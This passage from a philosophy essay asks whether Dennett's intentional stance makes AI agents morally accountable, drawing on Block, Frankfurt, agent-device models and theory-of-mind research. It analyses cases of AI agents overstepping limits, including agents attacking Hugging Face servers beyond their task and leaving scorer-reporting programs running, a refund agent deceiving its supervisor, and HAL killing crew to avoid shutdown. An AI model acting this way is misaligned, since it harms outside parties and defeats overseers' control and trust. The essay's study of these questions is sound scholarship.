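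Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications in detail. The AI systems that made them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive in giving a malicious file a harmless description. A model that does this will tend to find that agents had reasons for what they did, so the transcripts may make the intentional stance look more successful than it was.

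Smith and colleagues warn that the reasoning in a model's chain of thought does not always match what drives its behaviour, though they accept that a plainly stated plan to deceive is usually good evidence of a real one. Agents in the attack often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them, and seem to have hoped to find something useful.

An observer can predict some of the behaviour just as well with a cruder rule, that agents on the message board do what the rest of the board is doing. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. But the observer needs the agents' beliefs and goals to predict what they will look for at Hugging Face, or to explain why an agent would ruin its own run to learn something about a scorer.

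Premise 4 also requires that the agents represented their actions as forbidden or harmful, and the evidence that they did is fairly good. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues often found agents noting that they were going beyond what they were supposed to do. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." They found no agent that concluded the attack was part of its task. But these thoughts rarely changed the agents' behavior, so an observer who took them as signs of a strong desire to stay within the rules would have made many wrong predictions.

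All of these explanations came after the fact. One of the investigators later wrote a personal post for the blog Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She may have misjudged what the agents could do rather than what they wanted, so her surprise does not show that the intentional stance failed. It does suggest that the agents' motives were easier to find in July's transcripts than they would have been to predict in June. The incident therefore supports premise 4 for particular agents over a few days, where the observer can read their instructions and reasoning. It does not show that anyone can predict the same agents equally well on a new kind of task.

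### Model, character, run or group

Wijk and colleagues use "agent" to mean a single run, which is one copy of a model working on one task with its own record of what it has done. An observer could also take the intentional stance toward the model itself, a character the model is playing, or a group of runs. Her choice affects what she can predict and what she would blame.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI calls its "highly persistent internal model". The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use. Knowing that the model is persistent helps an observer predict that a copy with an impossible task will keep looking for a way around it, but not which copies will attack someone. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 700 took part in the attack. Blaming the model would also be odd for GPT-5.6 Sol, because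 other copies of it did most of the investigators' analysis of the attack.

The character matters most when a prompt gives the model a role. Smith and colleagues discuss a well-known test in which a model plays Alpha, a trading bot that can trade on an illegal tip and then has to report to its boss. If Alpha hides the tip, an observer can explain this by saying that Alpha wants to avoid trouble, and can use the same goal to predict what Alpha will tell the next person who asks. But the model may only be following what it takes to be an instruction to play a dishonest trader. To predict what happens when someone ends the role-play, the observer has to consider the model rather than Alpha. If the model did take the scene for fiction, blaming it for Alpha's lie would be like blaming an actor for a murder his character commits.

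Individual runs differed a good deal, even when they used the same model. One agent recognised that another was attacking Hugging Face, called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* asked for this agent's name so that people could honour and remember "virtuous agents". The commenter was praising one run. If praise and blame belonged to the model instead, the same model would deserve honour for refusing to take part and blame for the attack.

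It is not always clear where a run begins and ends. Technical faults sometimes returned an agent to an earlier state and wiped its recent memory, while its messages stayed on the board. One agent found messages it did not remember sending. Another agent, PHASEONE10841, was running out of time and passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent, which called it "my predecessor", took over its work and then gave assignments to many others. An observer could better predict what would happen next by following the notes than by following either run.

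Some behaviour is easiest to predict by treating the group as the agent. Several agents set up programs to send information about the scorer to the board after the agents had submitted their answers and stopped running, so they could never see the results. An agent that wanted only to pass its own task would have little reason to do this, but it makes sense as part of a joint effort to understand the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that probably no single agent of similar ability could have.

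However, the group was not a very orderly agent. Its members invented rules for vetoing one another's plans, but some ignored the rules, and one announced a risky plan and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. Individual runs also weighed their own interests. Just before submitting, one run deleted its program for reporting on the scorer because it judged that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit to others. A prediction based only on the group's goal would have been wrong about that run.

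The cooperation also has a less intentional explanation. According to SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Eric Wallace said agents with different tasks helped one another because they reasoned that it could save everyone time. But another researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may be why they treated messages from other agents as instructions. If so, a rule such as "do what other agents ask" might predict much of their behavior, with no need to ascribe a goal to the group.

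The group also affected what each member did. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* describes OpenAI's finding that contact with the board made some agents more willing to take risks such as breaking into other companies' servers. One agent gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing. An observer looking at that agent alone might have expected it to stop. Whether the others' influence would reduce its share of the blame is a separate question, and people also disagree about it for human crowds.

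When OpenAI deactivated the research model, it stopped every copy, including any that would have refused to take part. That is a sensible precaution against another attack, but it would be hard to defend as a punishment, because the evidence of beliefs, goals and knowingly broken rules comes from particular runs, most of which had already ended.

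## The objection that the intentional stance covers too much

The intentional stance may work well on some AI agents, but it also works on many things that nobody would blame. Dennett gave several examples himself. In *Philosophy Now*, he described a thermostat as something that "wants" to maintain a certain temperature and regularly updates its "belief" about the temperature. In 1976, he imagined predicting that a potted ivy would grow around a corner because it "wants" to get out of the shade and "expects" to find light there.

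Dennett learned from loggers in Maine how useful it can be to talk about trees as if they had beliefs. Lighting a small fire under an apple tree in late autumn can "trick" it into "thinking" that spring has come, and it will blossom. Talking this way lets people predict and control trees without knowing the mechanisms inside them. Dennett therefore counted some plants as very low-grade intentional systems. He thought this wiser than trying to draw a line above which such interpretations become objectively true.

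The stance also works on chess computers, dogs and small children. A dog begs because it wants its supper and believes that begging will produce it. A toddler looks for the biscuits where she last saw them. If being an intentional system were enough for accountability, thermostats, ivies, chess computers, dogs and toddlers would all be accountable. They are not, so being an intentional system is not enough. Philosophers call this problem overgeneration, meaning that a criterion admits things that plainly do not belong. Corporations, which people also predict as agents, are a poor counterexample because many people do blame them.

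The bare version of the argument already excludes the chess computer, because it applies only to things that act in ways they themselves represent as forbidden or harmful. It also excludes ivies and thermostats, since we can predict their behavior without ascribing to them any belief about what is forbidden.

Dogs and children are harder to exclude. Suppose a dog takes sausages from the table only when its owner is out of the room, and slinks away when she comes back. The owner can predict this by ascribing to the dog a belief that the table is off limits. Or suppose a father has told his three-year-old not to draw on the walls. She draws behind the sofa, where he seldom looks, and tells him the cat did it. The refund agent gave its supervisor the same kind of evidence, a concealed act followed by a false report. The father may well scold his daughter, but few people would think she deserves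 resentment.

A defender of premise 3 could reply that the dog does not represent taking the sausages as forbidden and may only expect its owner to shout. But the refund agent, too, may only have expected its supervisor to stop the second payment. If representing an act as forbidden requires more than expecting someone to interfere, premise 3 no longer covers the dog, but the evidence is no longer good enough to show that it covers the refund agent either.

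The same difficulty arises with some adults. Dennett observed that people stop treating a man as accountable once they declare him insane, although their dealings with him hardly change unless his insanity is severe. Suppose such a man believes his neighbour is poisoning his water. He waits until the neighbour is asleep before breaking the pipes, because he knows the police would stop him. Anyone who knew about the delusion could predict his behaviour from the intentional stance, yet many people would excuse him.

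### Block's table and Peacocke's puppet

Most people would grant that dogs and small children have some beliefs and goals. If so, dogs and small children count against premise 3. Two thought experiments count against premise 1 because they describe things that behave exactly like a person but seem to have no beliefs.

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that holds a typed conversation by looking up every reply. Its programmers list every conversation that could be typed within an hour and in which at least one party talks sense. The list is finite because English has a finite number of words. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine repeats the process with the conversations that begin with those three sentences,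 and so on. To make the replies sound like one person's, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

Block held that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every clever reply in advance. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man seems brilliant until people find out how he does it.

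Block was attacking a behaviourist account of intelligence, which defines intelligence as the ability to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The example is also a problem for interpretivism, because an observer taking the intentional stance could predict the machine's replies about as well as she could predict Aunt Bertha's. By the standard Dennett adopted in 1981, the machine would then have beliefs.

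No one could build a full version of the machine. Block discusses a rough estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences, with about 100 sentences in an hour's conversation. That gives 10<sup>1500</sup> strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This is a good reply to anyone who says that having beliefs is just being predictable in the right way, but a weaker one to someone who treats predictability as a practical test, since no actual AI agent could pass by storing a table that large.

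Block thought that a machine that could learn and solve problems would be intelligent in its own right, even though people made it, just as a person's intelligence is her own however much her parents did to produce it. The difference between such a machine and a table-driven one matters for blame. If a table-driven machine handled refunds and lied to the supervisor, someone on the programming team would have written that lie for that very conversation, and the supervisor could blame that person. When an agent built on a language model tells the same lie, there may be no one who wrote it for that conversation.

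Christopher Peacocke's 1983 example, quoted in Alex Byrne's *Interpretivism*, is a human body with no brain, which a computer on Mars controls by radio. The computer stores a vast but finite list of what a typical human would do, given any past history and any present stimulation, so the body behaves in all circumstances as a human would. Peacocke concluded that it has no beliefs or desires and is "just a Martian marionette".

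Byrne finds this verdict debatable, but he thinks interpretivism could survive it. Interpretivists can tell their ideal interpreter about the inside of the body as well as its behaviour, and she can then refuse to ascribe beliefs to the body. They would have a problem only if she had to know whether the Martians were really thinking. The Martians might be puppets of Venusians, and the Venusians of Plutonians, so she might never reach an answer. Byrne avoids this regress by removing the Martians from the story. He argues that if someone shrank the computer to brain size and put it in the body's head, people's considered opinion of the body's mental life ought to stay the same.

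Without the Martians, the example is much like Block's, since it leaves a body that acts from a stored list. Byrne notes that Dennett and Davidson both think an interpreter doesn't need to look inside anyone's head. But an interpretivist who accepts Byrne's repair has to change premise 1, so that being reliably predictable gives something beliefs only if nothing disqualifying is going on inside it. Some AI researchers might similarly add that an intelligent system must avoid searching through possibilities that multiply at every step. Block replied that anyone who adds this has accepted his main point, that intelligence depends partly on inner processing.

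### Attempts to narrow the stance

Dennett's phrase "low-grade" suggests that agency comes in degrees, but accountability doesn't seem to rise with it. If it did, a thermostat would deserve a little blame for an overheated room, and it seems to deserve none. Agents would also be ranked wrongly if accountability rose with predictive success. The intentional stance often narrows a good chess computer's next move to a handful of options, but it predicts a tired two-year-old much less well. The computer would therefore be more accountable than the child, and perhaps more accountable than a tired adult.

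A defender could measure how broadly the intentional stance predicts a system's behavior, instead of how accurately. A chess computer is predictable as an agent only at chess, whereas the mother is predictable at work, in shops and in arguments. List also allows that a system's agency can be rich or narrow. Requiring enough breadth might include adults and exclude dogs and toddlers. But an AI agent that can pay refunds, book couriers and write software might meet this requirement without understanding why it is wrong to lie to a supervisor. If breadth matters because it usually comes with moral understanding, the defender should require moral understanding directly.

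A defender of premise 1 could apply List's stricter test for free will to beliefs and goals. That test requires an explanation in terms of choice to be clearly better than one without it. A thermostat fails because a simple mechanical rule explains its behavior just as well. List thinks a chess computer fails too, since one can describe it as a system that follows a fixed function from each board position to the next.

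Not everyone would agree about the chess computer. In 1976, Dennett called the intentional stance the only good strategy against a strong one. List concedes in a footnote that his alternative description may not really eliminate choice if stating the function requires mentioning the computer's objective. He also accepts that an AI system might be too complex to explain in non-intentional terms in practice, in which case it would pass the test as humans do.

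Dogs and small children pass List's test, whether or not the chess computer does. Nobody can use a description of a dog's nerve cells to explain why it waits for its owner to leave the kitchen. Block's machine may pass too, because the obvious alternative to ascribing beliefs to it is to consult a table with 10<sup>1500</sup> entries. (An observer could instead explain its replies by the programmers' choices, which would attribute the beliefs to the programmers, as Block thought we should.) List's test therefore makes premise 1 more plausible by removing some silly cases, but it doesn't make premise 3 more plausible.

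A defender of the intentional stance can add a condition that dogs and toddlers do not meet, such as an understanding of moral reasons. This deals with the counterexamples, but it concedes that being an intentional system is not enough for moral accountability.

How much this concedes depends on the condition. An observer can check for some conditions from the intentional stance. In the moral version of the argument, for example, she asks whether ascribing moral concern to a system gives the best predictions of what it does. The stance could then still be the only method needed to decide what to blame, even though most intentional systems would not qualify. If the condition is consciousness or a particular kind of inner processing, the stance is not enough even as a method. If Aunt Bertha is kind, a machine that looked up her replies would show as much concern for others as she does, and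 an observer would have to examine its workings to find out that it did not meet the condition.

### Comparing an agent model with a device model

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the question of whether to treat something as an agent into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that connects its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues. The observer begins by giving the two kinds of description equal probability. She then works out how probable the system's behaviour would be under each. By Bayes' rule, which states how evidence should change probabilities,

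odds of agent to device = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ P(behaviour | device).

Suppose the observer watches the refund agent handle ten requests. An agent model, in which the system wants to avoid the limit, gives each action a probability of 0.8. A device model equivalent to a coin toss gives each action a probability of 0.5. The probability of all ten actions is then 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.107, on the agent model and 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.001, on the device model. The odds are about 110 to 1 that the system is an agent.

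Now suppose an engineer suggests a better device model, the rule "split any request above the limit into two payments", which also gives each decision a probability of 0.8. The odds go back to even. The agent model predicts exactly as well as before, so the odds of 110 to 1 depended on how poorly the earlier device model predicted the decisions.

When two models predict equally well, the observer must choose between them on other grounds. Orseau and colleagues discuss a scheme that halves a description's initial weight for every extra bit it takes to write down. If the engineer's rule took seven more bits than the goal, the odds would be 128 to 1 in favor of the agent description. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A mechanical description of a network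 from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. They therefore think the network strongly invites the intentional stance, yet nobody blames it for anything.

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent models supposed that it was trying to reach one of the balloons, though it might make mistakes. On the device models, its next move depended only on its last move and on what was directly in front of it. The probabilities that they report imply roughly these odds:

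| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The random case shows that one kind of model can beat the other and still predict poorly. An observer who gave each of the four directions an equal chance would have predicted the random moves slightly better than either model. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grids like this one, so the experiments do not show how well it would work on anything like a refund agent.

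In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved that every system can be interpreted as pursuing a goal based on beliefs, though the interpretation may be trivial. If a system's behaviour involves no chance, there is always some combination of goal and beliefs that makes this behaviour the single best option. The observer can simply suppose the system believes that doing anything else, even once, would make success impossible. A faulty program that sends every payment in two halves would then "believe" that it could never succeed if it sent even one payment whole.

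*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a companion paper by the same team, questions whether anyone can, even in principle, tell agents from non-agents by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task. Orseau and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by allowing only four goals. If they had allowed the goal of moving in circles, an agent model would have predicted the circling triangle well. An observer can exclude such goals, or give them less weight because they take as long to describe as the behaviour itself, but the theorem does not require her to do either. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot yet distinguish better attributions from worse ones, but they suspect that trivial ones will rarely, if ever, help to explain what a real agent does.

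The theorem shows that anything can be interpreted as a rational agent, so interpretivists need an account of when one interpretation is better than another. Premise 1 can be no more precise than that account. The theorem does not refute Dennett, who required the stance to be useful and thought that it succeeds by picking out real patterns.

Orseau and colleagues' method is a reasonable start on such an account, but it cannot settle whether a system is open to blame, because nothing in the calculation refers to right and wrong. If the observer watched the refund agent handle ten more requests, and the two original models gave the same probabilities as before, the odds that the agent was pursuing a goal would rise from 110 to 1 to about 12,000 to 1. A dog's behavior could produce similar odds, and the observer would have learned nothing new about whether the agent understood why the limit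 mattered.

The method also gives Block's machine and Aunt Bertha the same odds if they behave the same way and the observer starts with the same probabilities for both. Those starting probabilities depend partly on the observer's background knowledge, so two observers can reach different results from the same behaviour.

A similar calculation might help with the moral version of the argument. The observer could compare two models of the refund agent, one in which it cares about the shop assistant's wages and one in which it cares only about getting payments through. A clear result would be evidence about what the agent responds to. She would still have to answer the separate moral question of whether that makes it a fitting target of blame.

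### Blameworthy people who are hard to predict

Accountability also doesn't require predictability, because some people are hard to predict and plainly to blame. Imagine a clerk who steals from the till on a whim. His colleagues would expect him to steal when he is short of money or when the manager is away, but he often doesn't steal on those days and does on others. They would still blame him for every theft, and they would not excuse him because nobody could have predicted it.

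A defender of interpretivism can point out that the intentional stance tolerates much irrationality. The triangle that took 66 steps instead of 36 still counted as an agent. In another trial, it headed for one balloon, then turned toward another. The device models beat an agent model with a single fixed goal by odds of about a trillion to one, but when Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change occasionally, the agent model won by an even larger margin. Perhaps the clerk, too, is an agent whose goals change often.

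But the more often an observer allows the thief's goals to change, the less she can predict about what he will do next. After each theft, she can say that he wanted the money at that moment and believed nobody was looking, because some goal and belief will fit almost anything he does. If his thefts followed no pattern, he would be like the triangle moving at random, and the calculation might favour treating him as a device, even though people would still blame him.

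Compulsion is the reverse case. List observes that people do not hold someone who acts out of compulsion responsible in the way they would a competent adult in normal circumstances. But compulsions can make behaviour very easy to predict. Suppose a woman has a compulsion to steal from shops. Her husband knows that she will pocket something small whenever the staff are busy and hide it from him at home. He can predict this by ascribing goals and beliefs to her, including the belief that stealing is forbidden. She is more predictable than the clerk, but most people would blame her less.

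The clerk's case makes it harder to believe that predictability is what makes people accountable. If it were, a developer could make the refund agent less blameworthy just by adding some randomness to its decisions. But the case alone does not refute the sufficiency claim, because predictability could be enough for accountability without being necessary.

Erratic behaviour does create a problem of evidence with AI agents that it does not create with people, because an observer has to rely much more on what an AI agent does. If the refund agent's behaviour followed no pattern, she would have little reason to think it had done wrong on a whim rather than malfunctioned.

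## Beliefs about beliefs as a condition of responsibility

A defender of the intentional stance needs to say what accountable adults have that dogs and toddlers lack. Part of Dennett's answer was the ability to have beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires, though he did not think this ability was enough for accountability. An observer can look for it from the intentional stance by checking whether ascribing such states helps predict what a system does.

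### Orders of intentionality

Dennett took one of his examples from a letter by Peter Ashley, who let his dog sleep in only one chair. One evening Ashley was sitting in it, and the dog whimpered in front of him, but he stayed seated. She then went to the front door and scratched at it. When he got up to let her out, she ran back and climbed into the chair.

An observer could ascribe thoughts of different orders to the dog, depending on how many mental states sit inside one another:

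| Order | Ascription |
|---|---|
| First | She wants the chair. |
| Second | She believes that Ashley wants to stay in the chair. |
| Third | She wants Ashley to believe that she wants to go out. |

Dennett called something a second-order intentional system if people ascribe to it beliefs or desires about beliefs or desires, its own or someone else's. He also adopted the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's rule that an observer should ascribe only the simplest, lowest-order states needed to explain the behaviour. A dog that begs for supper need not believe that begging makes its owner believe it is hungry. It may believe only that begging brings supper, much as a person puts a coin in a sweet machine without expecting the machine to form beliefs about her.

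Deception is a good place to look for beliefs about beliefs, because a trick works only if the victim believes something false. But Dennett thought Ashley's dog had probably just learned that scratching brings Ashley to the door, since scratching was presumably how she usually got out. If she had done something new, such as running to the window and growling, he would have had to ascribe more to her than this learned association.

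Some birds feign a broken wing to lure predators away from their nests. A bird has probably not had the chance to train each predator, so the supper-machine explanation does not fit. But the behaviour is instinctive, and birds do it even when they have better reasons to stay on the nest. Dennett nevertheless insisted that, for purposes of prediction, the bird is as much a second-order intentional system as any human. Nobody holds the bird morally accountable for deceiving the predator, so being a second-order system in this sense cannot be enough for accountability.

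The refund agent told its supervisor that its two payments were for unrelated complaints. The obvious interpretation is that it wanted her to believe this, which is a second-order desire. A lower-order interpretation is that it had learned that such answers stopped further questions. An engineer could test these interpretations by changing what the supervisor knows. Suppose the supervisor first says that both payments carry the same order number. An agent that tracks her beliefs should drop the story or find a better one, while an agent with a fixed habit would repeat it.

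### The six conditions of personhood

In his 1976 paper, Dennett listed six conditions for being a person in the moral sense:

1. It is rational.
2. People ascribe beliefs, desires or other mental states to it.
3. People take a certain stance toward it.
4. It can reciprocate by taking that stance toward others.
5. It can communicate in language.
6. It is conscious in a special way, which Dennett explained as self-consciousness.

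Any intentional system is rational, has mental states and can be understood through the intentional stance. Each later condition depends on the ones before it. Something must be an intentional system to reciprocate, must reciprocate to use language, and must use language to be self-conscious in the way that responsibility requires.

Dennett based the step from reciprocity to language on Paul Grice's theory of meaning. Suppose a father leaves a plate that his daughter has broken where his wife will see it. He wants his wife to believe that his daughter broke it, but he has not told her so, and his plan works even if she never realises that he left it there. If he says "she broke it", he relies on his wife recognising that he intends her to believe it, so he has a third-order intention, though he may never consciously think of it.

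Dennett concluded that people did not really communicate with computers when they wrote programs in Fortran, an early programming language, because the program ran whether or not the machine recognised what they intended. His conclusion is less clearly true of language models. A customer who writes "my coffee machine arrived in pieces" probably wants her money back, and the refund agent can help her only if it responds to what she wants as well as to what she wrote.

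Self-consciousness comes last because Dennett, following Elizabeth Anscombe, required a responsible person to be aware of what she is doing and able to give her reasons. In a note on negligence, he allowed that people can be responsible for results they failed to notice but should have foreseen, provided they were aware of the action that led to them.

Dennett declined to call the six conditions jointly sufficient. He thought that the concept of a person sets an ideal, which human beings only approximate. Nobody meets the conditions if we apply them strictly, and he thought any looser threshold would be arbitrary. He also saw a particular problem with blame, because he regarded just conduct as part of the ideal. Evidence that someone knowingly and freely did wrong is therefore also a reason to doubt that he is a person.

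That last worry seems exaggerated, because a clerk can fall well short of an ideal of justice and still know what he is doing. The problem of the pass mark is more serious for AI agents. Developers may improve an agent's reasoning and self-knowledge a little with every version, and Dennett's account gives no way to tell which version would be the first that people could blame.

Young, in *On Dennett's Conditions of Personhood*, replied that higher-order thought is not even necessary. He imagined Grundy, an intelligent creature with feelings but no beliefs about anyone's beliefs, who mistakes humans for hostile machines and tries to destroy them. Young thought that people would hold Grundy accountable, since someone has to answer for his crimes. He added that employers can owe damages for injuries they never intended, and that the law once held horses liable for throwing their riders.

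The cases of the employers and the horses are examples of liability, which does not require blame. Grundy is a harder case, but he resembles the man who believes that his neighbour is poisoning his water. If Grundy cannot discover that his victims have minds, people have good reason to stop him but little reason to resent him.

Young had a better objection to the way Dennett ascribes higher-order thoughts. Suppose the vibrations of an angry voice restore a faulty television's picture. Its owner could predict this by supposing that the television knows he is angry and is sorry. If useful prediction is enough, the television meets the higher-order condition, so the condition is too broad. Dennett's lowest-order rule would exclude the television, because the vibrations already explain what happens. But Young pointed out that a mechanical explanation of human behaviour may also exist in principle,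 in which case the rule would exclude people too. To avoid this, Dennett needs to compare only explanations that someone could use, which makes the higher-order condition depend on what observers can work out.

### Deep Blue and HAL

Dennett applied the condition to machines in his 1997 essay *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, which the MIT Press Reader republished in 2020. He began with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of a 1996 match that Kasparov went on to win.

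Dennett argued that Deep Blue deserved the credit for that game because its designers, including Murray Campbell and Feng-hsiung Hsu, had not found the winning moves. While Kasparov was attacking its king, the computer calculated that it had time to capture a stray pawn, a move Campbell would not have dared to consider. People can congratulate the designers, as they might congratulate Kasparov's teachers, but the teachers did not win Kasparov's games.

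Deserving credit for a chess game falls far short of full moral responsibility. Cheating was "literally unthinkable" to Deep Blue, and nothing else it could do on a chessboard would have been wrong. A human grandmaster might have to decide whether to lose on purpose to save someone's life, and others might blame her for refusing. Deep Blue would have needed to know about much more than chess to face such a choice. It would also have needed to monitor its own thinking for bad habits and dead ends, which requires beliefs about its beliefs and desires about its desires.

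Dennett called such higher-order intentionality a precondition for moral responsibility. He gave little argument for this in the essay, but a February 1996 draft cited his paper on personhood in support. Deep Blue monitored itself a little, since it avoided searching the same line of play twice, but its designers had fixed that policy in advance. It could not discuss or criticise its style of play, so nobody could teach it to play differently by talking to it.

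HAL is the computer that controls a spaceship in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Two of the astronauts, Frank and Dave, suspect that it is malfunctioning and discuss disconnecting it. HAL kills Frank and three hibernating crew members, and Dave then disconnects it.

Dennett thought that HAL, unlike Deep Blue, might qualify as responsible. HAL remarks that it has never seen anything quite like a certain fault, so it not only reacts to the fault but also notices that it is new. It complains that it cannot get rid of a suspicion. Near the end it assures Dave of its enthusiasm for the mission, which may be sincere or may be a desperate ploy. For Dennett, HAL could not mean this assurance unless it were also able to give it insincerely.

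He also required HAL to have some understanding of, or empathy with, the human condition. He expected that in practice a machine could acquire this only through years of learning in a body, though he thought a machine that got the same knowledge another way would have the same moral standing. Language models have since learned a great deal about human life from text, but it is much less certain that they have the understanding Dennett had in mind.

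Dennett then considered the excuses a court might accept from a human defendant. For example, HAL might have been insane. It has states that work much like emotions, and a broken component or the stress of the mission could have disturbed them. Dennett thought that such a diagnosis, if confirmed, should reduce HAL's responsibility as it would a person's.

HAL's training might also have amounted to brainwashing. Dennett's test was whether HAL could still think for itself, by which he meant being open to persuasion, new evidence and further considerations. The only sign that it could not was that it had made a mistake, although its makers called it incapable of error. Dennett dismissed this sign because a computer that relies on shortcuts to solve hard problems will sometimes get them wrong.

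This test is useful for AI agents because developers shape all of them by training. By Dennett's standard, training does not excuse the refund agent if it would still stop splitting payments when given a good reason. If it would continue no matter what anyone told it, it has some excuse. But a clerk who has made himself unresponsive to reasons should not get the same excuse, so the test needs to consider how someone became that way.

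The last excuse is duress, which applies to people who act rationally under a terrible threat. If Dennett had to defend HAL in court, he would argue that Dave assaulted HAL by disconnecting it but did not murder it, because he removed its memory units without destroying them. HAL may not have known that anyone could revive it, and its trainers may be to blame for that. It may also have believed that the mission would fail without it. Dennett did not reach a verdict, but he suggested that people decide such cases by asking what they would have done in HAL's place. Self-defence might cover the killing of Frank, but the hibernating crew were not threatening anyone.

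### Wanting to have different desires

Frankfurt (1971) proposed a narrower condition in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. As Sider summarises Frankfurt's terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. A second-order volition is a desire that a certain desire be one's will, meaning the desire that actually moves one to act.

Someone might want to crave heroin to learn what the craving is like, without wanting to take any. She has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. An addict who wants his craving not to move him to act does have a second-order volition, even when he gives in. Frankfurt called anyone who has no second-order volitions, and so does not care which of their desires they act on, a "wanton". A wanton can still reason well about how to get what it wants. Frankfurt thought that all nonhuman animals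 and small children are wantons, and Dennett could think of no plausible counterexample.

A skilled deceiver could have many beliefs about other people's beliefs and still be a wanton. Dennett said that, unlike a wanton, a person who acts on a second-order volition treats herself as she would treat someone else. She asks herself for reasons, argues with herself, and perhaps offers herself a bribe. He thought that this self-questioning has to be conscious, unlike the complicated intentions behind ordinary speech. Changing a desire by taking a pill would not count.

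The refund agent has instructions to work quickly and to respect a limit. If it follows whichever instruction has more influence on it at the time, it is a wanton. It would look less like one if it noticed that its haste kept leading it to break the limit and asked the supervisor to take over urgent complaints. A sentence about resisting temptation in its chain of thought would be weaker evidence, because developers train language models on human writing, which contains many such sentences.

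### Whether models keep track of other people's beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe, know and want. Psychologists often test it with false-belief stories. A child hears that someone put an object in one place and left, and that the object was then moved. She passes if she expects the person to look in the original place.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Michal Kosinski gave language models forty newly written false-belief tasks. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. But in 2023 Tomer Ullman had shown that small changes to such tasks could make an earlier model, GPT-3.5, answer wrongly. In one standard story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", so the person who finds it expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model could still answer that she would expect chocolate,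 even though she could see the popcorn. This suggests that it had learned the usual answer to a familiar kind of story.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in harder tests. A typical question asks where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four people watched someone move the cake, and all knew the others were watching, a model can answer by remembering the last move. In Hi-ToM, an existing benchmark, only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions required a different event for each layer of belief.

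They wrote 1,000 questions that did require this, 200 at each order from one to five, and tested four recent models on them, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. When the models answered directly, average accuracy fell from 73.5% at first order to 44.6% at second, 43.6% at third and 20.0% at fourth. With extended reasoning, fourth-order accuracy was 60.5%. Some of this success may come from a shortcut, because the correct answers to the deepest questions tended to be places from early in the story.

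The human volunteers also struggled, answering 6.7% of the fourth-order questions correctly, though they could not reread the stories. People do not need to be good at fourth-order puzzles to be accountable, and AI agents should not need to be either. Dennett first explained reciprocity through second-order states, but he concluded from Grice's account of meaning that genuine reciprocity requires third-order intentions. He did not ask for higher orders than that. The weak second-order and third-order results without extended reasoning are therefore more relevant than the failures at higher orders.

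Some evidence from inside models suggests that they track beliefs. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that they could separately read what a character believed and what was actually true from the internal activity of two small models. The same overview warns that models that correctly state what someone believes do not always act accordingly. A refund agent might pass every story test and still fail to consider what its supervisor knows when it answers her.

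### Whether models know their own states

A model's beliefs about its own mental states are harder to test, because a model can describe an inner life by imitating what people write about theirs. To address this, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the pattern of activity that a word such as "dust" produced in Anthropic's Claude models, and later added that pattern to a model's activity. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one.

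With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Lindsey also checked that the injections did not make the model answer yes to unrelated questions.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the word was intentional. The model answered that it was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity from before that word, it answered that the word was intentional. Its answer seems to depend on its earlier state and not just the text. This is a little like the awareness of one's own acts that Dennett required, but it also means that an experimenter can make a model claim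 an act it did not choose.

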